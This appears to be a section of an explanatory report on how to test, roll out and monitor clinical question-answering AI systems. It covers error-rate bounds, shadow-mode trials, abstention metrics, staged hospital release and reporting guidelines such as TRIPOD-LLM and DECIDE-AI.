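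The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the answers are independent and that the graders notice every severe error. SmartGuideline's developers ran 1,000 questions ten times each to measure how consistent the wording was. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so the *n* in the bound should be much closer to 1,000 than to 10,000. If graders miss half of the severe errors, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

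One severe error in 3,000 answers raises the upper bound on the severe-error rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The developer should find the cause before going further, as the SmartGuideline team planned to do after any false statement that could affect diagnosis or treatment. The next test should use new questions, because a developer can correct one answer without fixing the fault that caused the error.

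### Questions like the ones doctors ask

A large test can still give the wrong error rate if its questions differ from those in real use. Suppose a system makes a severe error on 1% of drug questions and 0.1% of all others. If drug questions make up 2% of the test, the overall rate will be about 0.12%. But about 14% of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence are about drugs, and with that mix the rate would be 0.23%, nearly twice as high.

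The upper bound on the error rate is also much weaker for one kind of question than for all questions together. A random sample of 3,000 physicians' questions would include about 420 on drugs, so finding no errors in those answers would rule out only error rates above 0.7% for drug questions. A better plan is to include extra questions on doses, pregnancy and kidney failure, report their error rates separately, and then weight the results to match real use.

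The best source of test questions is a random sample of those clinicians have already asked, with patients' identifying details removed but the original abbreviations and spelling mistakes kept. Exam questions are a poor substitute because they supply the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA. This score is impressive, but it is weak evidence that a paragraph on apixaban will include the right warning.

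The sample should also include questions that no guideline covers. SmartGuideline's testers drew all their questions from the national guidance and drug reference that the system searches.

### Running the system out of sight

In a silent run, or "shadow mode", the system works on live cases but clinicians don't see its output, so a bad answer can't affect a patient. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicted blocked kidneys in infants. In earlier tests it had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it would rank an infant with a blockage above one without it 90% of the time. On new patients the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found differences in the infants' ages, which kidney was affected and the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91.

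That model wasn't a question-answering system, but doctors' questions can also differ from test questions in unexpected ways. Even a difference in wording can affect whether an answer is correct. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) asked a model questions about patients' records, wording each question in two equivalent ways. In 38 of 1,664 pairs, the model answered only one version correctly.

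A silent run can also show that a safeguard targets a problem that doesn't occur in practice. TORTUS had a filter to stop users from manipulating it. The filter worked in offline tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate the system. Another safeguard, which removed invented content, worked in both settings.

Answering systems are hard to test silently, because no doctor will type questions into a system that never replies. With doctors' agreement, a hospital could copy the questions they send to its existing reference tool and have the new system answer them without showing them the answers. Experts would then grade a sample of the answers. This would reveal missing papers and trouble with vague questions, but not how doctors react to the answers or what they ask next.

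The Royal College of Radiologists has guidance on silent evaluation, also called shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that an NHS team first ran its software this way, in line with the guidance, and then used the results in its safety case. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how organisations oversee clinical AI, cites work that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation for healthcare as a whole. Other colleges could adapt the radiologists' guidance for answering systems.

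### From a few clinicians to a whole hospital

Clinicians should first use the system on written cases, where researchers can plant wrong answers without endangering anyone. Researchers should measure how often these clinicians act on a wrong dose or fail to notice a missing warning, compared with colleagues who use their normal resources. This matters much more than whether clinicians like the answers. In a workshop with 19 trainee family doctors, everyone who rated a selection of SmartGuideline's answers thought that clinical consensus supported them at least moderately, but these ratings don't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong answer.

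The comparison with normal practice matters because doctors make severe errors too. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Assessors found high potential for harm in 0.8% of the physicians' records, 2% of ChatGPT's and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. ChatGPT's rate is hard to defend when the physicians' rate is 0.8%, but it would have been an improvement if theirs had been 5%.

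A hospital can then release the system to a small group before expanding access. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that did this with an assistant it built to answer from patient records, local documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties had 482 conversations with the assistant. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months.

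A pilot of that size is good for finding common faults and confusing screens. But even if experts had read all 482 conversations and found no severe errors, the upper bound on the rate of severe errors would have been 0.6%, or about 90 conversations in the following five months. An intermediate stage, such as using the system in two or three departments for several months, would reveal rarer faults before the whole hospital depends on it.

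If the hospital randomly chooses which departments get the system first, it can also fairly compare their prescribing errors with those of the departments still waiting. This costs little, but it has to be done before every department has access.

### When the system should decline or ask

A system should decline when it finds no adequate evidence or when the question falls outside its approved use, and ask for details when a missing fact would change the answer. Two figures describe how well it chooses what to answer:

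coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers ÷ questions answered

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. With a stricter setting, it answers only 80 of them and gets 76 right. Selective accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, while coverage falls to 80%. The doctor avoids six wrong answers but loses 14 right ones. This is a good exchange if the wrong answers were dangerous and the doctor can easily look up the unanswered questions.

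Selective accuracy is misleading on its own because a system can raise it by answering only easy questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing systems at the same coverage.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, and on SciFact. When the models answered only the questions on which they were most confident, the share of wrong answers fell sharply. The results also showed differences between models with similar ordinary accuracy.

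Simply telling a model that it may decline works less reliably. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the small model Qwen3-14B declined 22% of medical questions when given only instructions, but about 1% when also given worked examples. With instructions alone, its accuracy was 37%, down from 48% when it had to answer everything. Even if the 37% counts every refusal as a mistake, the model was right on only 48% of the questions it answered, so declining some questions did not make it more reliable on the rest.

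SmartGuideline's two rounds of tests come closest to clinical use. The table shows how often each system made plausible false statements and how often it failed to answer, but omits the report's distinction between serious and minor false statements.

| Round and system | Answers with false statements | Failures to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4o, same round | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |
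| Later SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o, same round | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The later version answered far more questions with no false statements found, so greater coverage doesn't always reduce accuracy. Part of the gain came from adding drug information to the guidelines it searched. The system still failed on some wordings. For example, it could list the signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

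These tests do not show that the answers were complete. The MHRA's report uses "omission" to mean a failure to answer, so an answer that left out a vital warning would not have counted as an omission. The report also assigns no clinical risk to a missing answer, because it gives the doctor nothing to act on. This is too generous for urgent questions, because a refusal delays the doctor. But a refusal is at least visible, unlike a missing warning. Participants in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* thought that missing information can sometimes do as much harm as false information.

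Developers can use data to set the confidence cutoff below which a system declines to answer. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) starts with questions whose answers are known and a confidence score for each reply. For each possible cutoff, it estimates the error rate among the replies that would get through and adds a margin for chance. It then picks the cutoff that lets through the most replies while keeping the estimate under a chosen limit, such as 5%. The guarantee on the error rate fails if real questions are harder than those used to set the cutoff. The method also counts a fatal dose like any other error unless the developer sets a separate limit for severe errors, which would require thousands of graded answers.

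Asking for details can help more than declining to answer. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested whether models recognised four dangerous causes of back pain. When the models received answers to a structured questionnaire, unsafe responses fell from 48 to 16 for ChatGPT and from 38 to 28 for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek did slightly worse on one of the four conditions with these answers. The researchers supplied the questionnaire, so a system that has to choose its own questions may gain less.

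### Monitoring a system that keeps changing

After release, experts should regularly grade a random sample of answers. If they check 300 a month and find no severe error for ten months, the upper bound on the severe error rate falls to 0.1%, but only if the system has stayed the same, which is unlikely. Bruce reports that OpenEvidence introduced three new models in September 2026 alone. Experts should also read extra answers on high-risk subjects, because a random sample of 300 may include very few about pregnancy or dialysis.

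Monitoring can't rely only on clinicians' complaints. Yuksel found that feedback declined once the assistant became routine, and clinicians can't report errors they haven't noticed. In Britain, they can report harmful software through the Yellow Card scheme. Many associate the scheme only with drug side effects, and participants in the MHRA's workshop said that many clinicians don't know it covers AI. A "report this answer" button that sends the question, the answer and the software version to both the company and the hospital would make reporting easier.

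Automatic monitoring can add early warnings. The MHRA's *AI Airlock PMS Simulation Report* describes FAMOS, a dashboard that tracks the output of AI products in real time. For an answering system, such a dashboard could show a sudden rise in refusals or a fall in the number of recent papers cited, but not whether a dose was right. It could also track how long doctors spend on each answer and how often they open references. The MHRA's second report suggests similar measures, such as review time, to detect when users start to check less carefully.

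Every change to the model, its instructions or the index needs a new test. A faulty index alone can spoil the answers, as happened when the University of Aveiro's index was missing a million papers. NHS England developed a plan for such changes to Safe Summarisation, its tool for writing discharge summaries. Templeman-Coleman (2026) gives the team's account in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*. According to the MHRA, the plan covers changes to instructions, reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring itself. Each type of change has a trigger, required evidence and human sign-off. Under the plan, a new version cannot be released if it misses the thresholds for measures such as invented content and completeness.

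The team also found that a model judge was not enough on its own, and that replacing the underlying model could be a minor or major change. Switching to another model in the same family might be minor, while switching to one that reasons differently might require much more testing.

An answering system could be tested with the same design, using a fixed set of dangerous questions. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) offers one way to build that set. Its researchers used a language model to pick 6,632 of 32,155 guideline recommendations for which an omission, delay or mistake could lead to severe harm within hours or days. Clinicians would need to check the model's selection. Each retest also needs some new questions, or developers will gradually tune the system to the fixed ones.

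A small general retest is a poor way to detect severe errors. If an update raises their rate from one to two in 1,000 answers, a retest of 300 ordinary questions has a 55% chance of finding none. A company can get better evidence by running the new version alongside the old one, without showing clinicians the new answers, and having experts read the pairs of answers that differ on a dose, a warning or a recommendation.

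Hospitals and companies should agree in advance when to withdraw a system and who can do it at night. When someone reports an error like the dangerous dose that the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy described, the company should block similar questions at once, return to an earlier version if it was safe, and search its records for other doctors who received the same advice. Doctors who prescribed the dose recently may still have time to change it, but the company can warn them only if it has stored each answer with its date and version.

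Few organisations have published results from this kind of monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice. Companies say they support monitoring. For example, Bond (2026), who works for Wolters Kluwer, which sells UpToDate, argues for expert oversight and continuous validation in *Grounding Clinical AI in Evidence*. A monthly count of audited answers and severe errors would be more convincing than a commitment to oversight.

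### What studies have to report

Reporting guidelines help outsiders judge whether a test applies to the product they are considering. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems. Under the guideline, researchers should report the model's version, when they ran it, the instructions they gave it, and the intended users and level of human oversight. They should also describe the assessors' qualifications and how closely the assessors agreed. If the model is updated, they should report results for the new version, because a good result for an earlier version is weak evidence about a later one.

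The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers the stage when a few clinicians first use a system with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers should report who the users were and what training they had, how often they departed from the system's advice and why, any changes to the system during the study, and significant errors and their possible effects on patients. A newer checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), also covers language models.

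Many studies fall short of these standards. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies and found that they often left out details of their instructions and data. Of the eight studies in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, none published its instructions in full, and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models.

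A study can follow a reporting checklist and still be unsound, and the system it tests can still be unsafe. For example, a company could report every TRIPOD-LLM item for a test of 24 easy questions. TRIPOD-LLM covers the types of error but not specifically their severity, so a hospital should also request information on severity.

### How much proof to demand before release

The strongest argument for requiring strict proof before clinical use is that a fault in a popular system can reach thousands of doctors before anyone notices a pattern. The argument against is that doctors already answer the same questions, often from memory, and will keep making mistakes while the system is tested.

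Suppose a hospital's doctors have 10,000 questions a month and make severe errors on five in 1,000. Each month of delay allows 30 avoidable errors if a new system would cut that rate to two in 1,000, but each month of use adds 30 if the system would raise it to eight. A test of 280 answers could mislead the hospital, because the worse system would have an 11% chance of showing no severe errors. With 3,000 answers, the hospital could expect about six severe errors from the better system and 24 from the worse one.

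Grading 3,000 answers is a modest job for a company of any size. If two physicians each spend ten minutes on every answer, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about four weeks for a team of 25 physicians each grading ten hours a week. Knowing which of the two systems the hospital is getting justifies a month's delay.

Proof that these systems improve patients' outcomes is much harder to get. A trial may need more than 100,000 patients, and the company would probably have replaced the model before the trial ended. Requiring such a trial before any release would keep useful systems from doctors for years, so hospitals should first require the large test, the silent run and the trial with planted errors, then study patients' outcomes during the staged release.

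The standard should also depend on the use. Participants in the MHRA's hallucination workshop suggested "no-go areas", where a language model should never act without human oversight, "caution zones" that need close supervision, and "safe zones" such as administrative work and research support. A summary of colchicine trials for a doctor preparing a lecture needs less proof than a dose for a patient on dialysis. If one product does both, a hospital could allow summaries first and block dosing questions until the evidence is good enough.

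The MHRA's second report warns that AI systems may become less safe if companies can't update them efficiently, because known faults and outdated advice stay in use. Companies should therefore be free to block a dangerous answer or restore an earlier tested version within minutes. But a new model should wait for the full retest, because it might introduce new faults.
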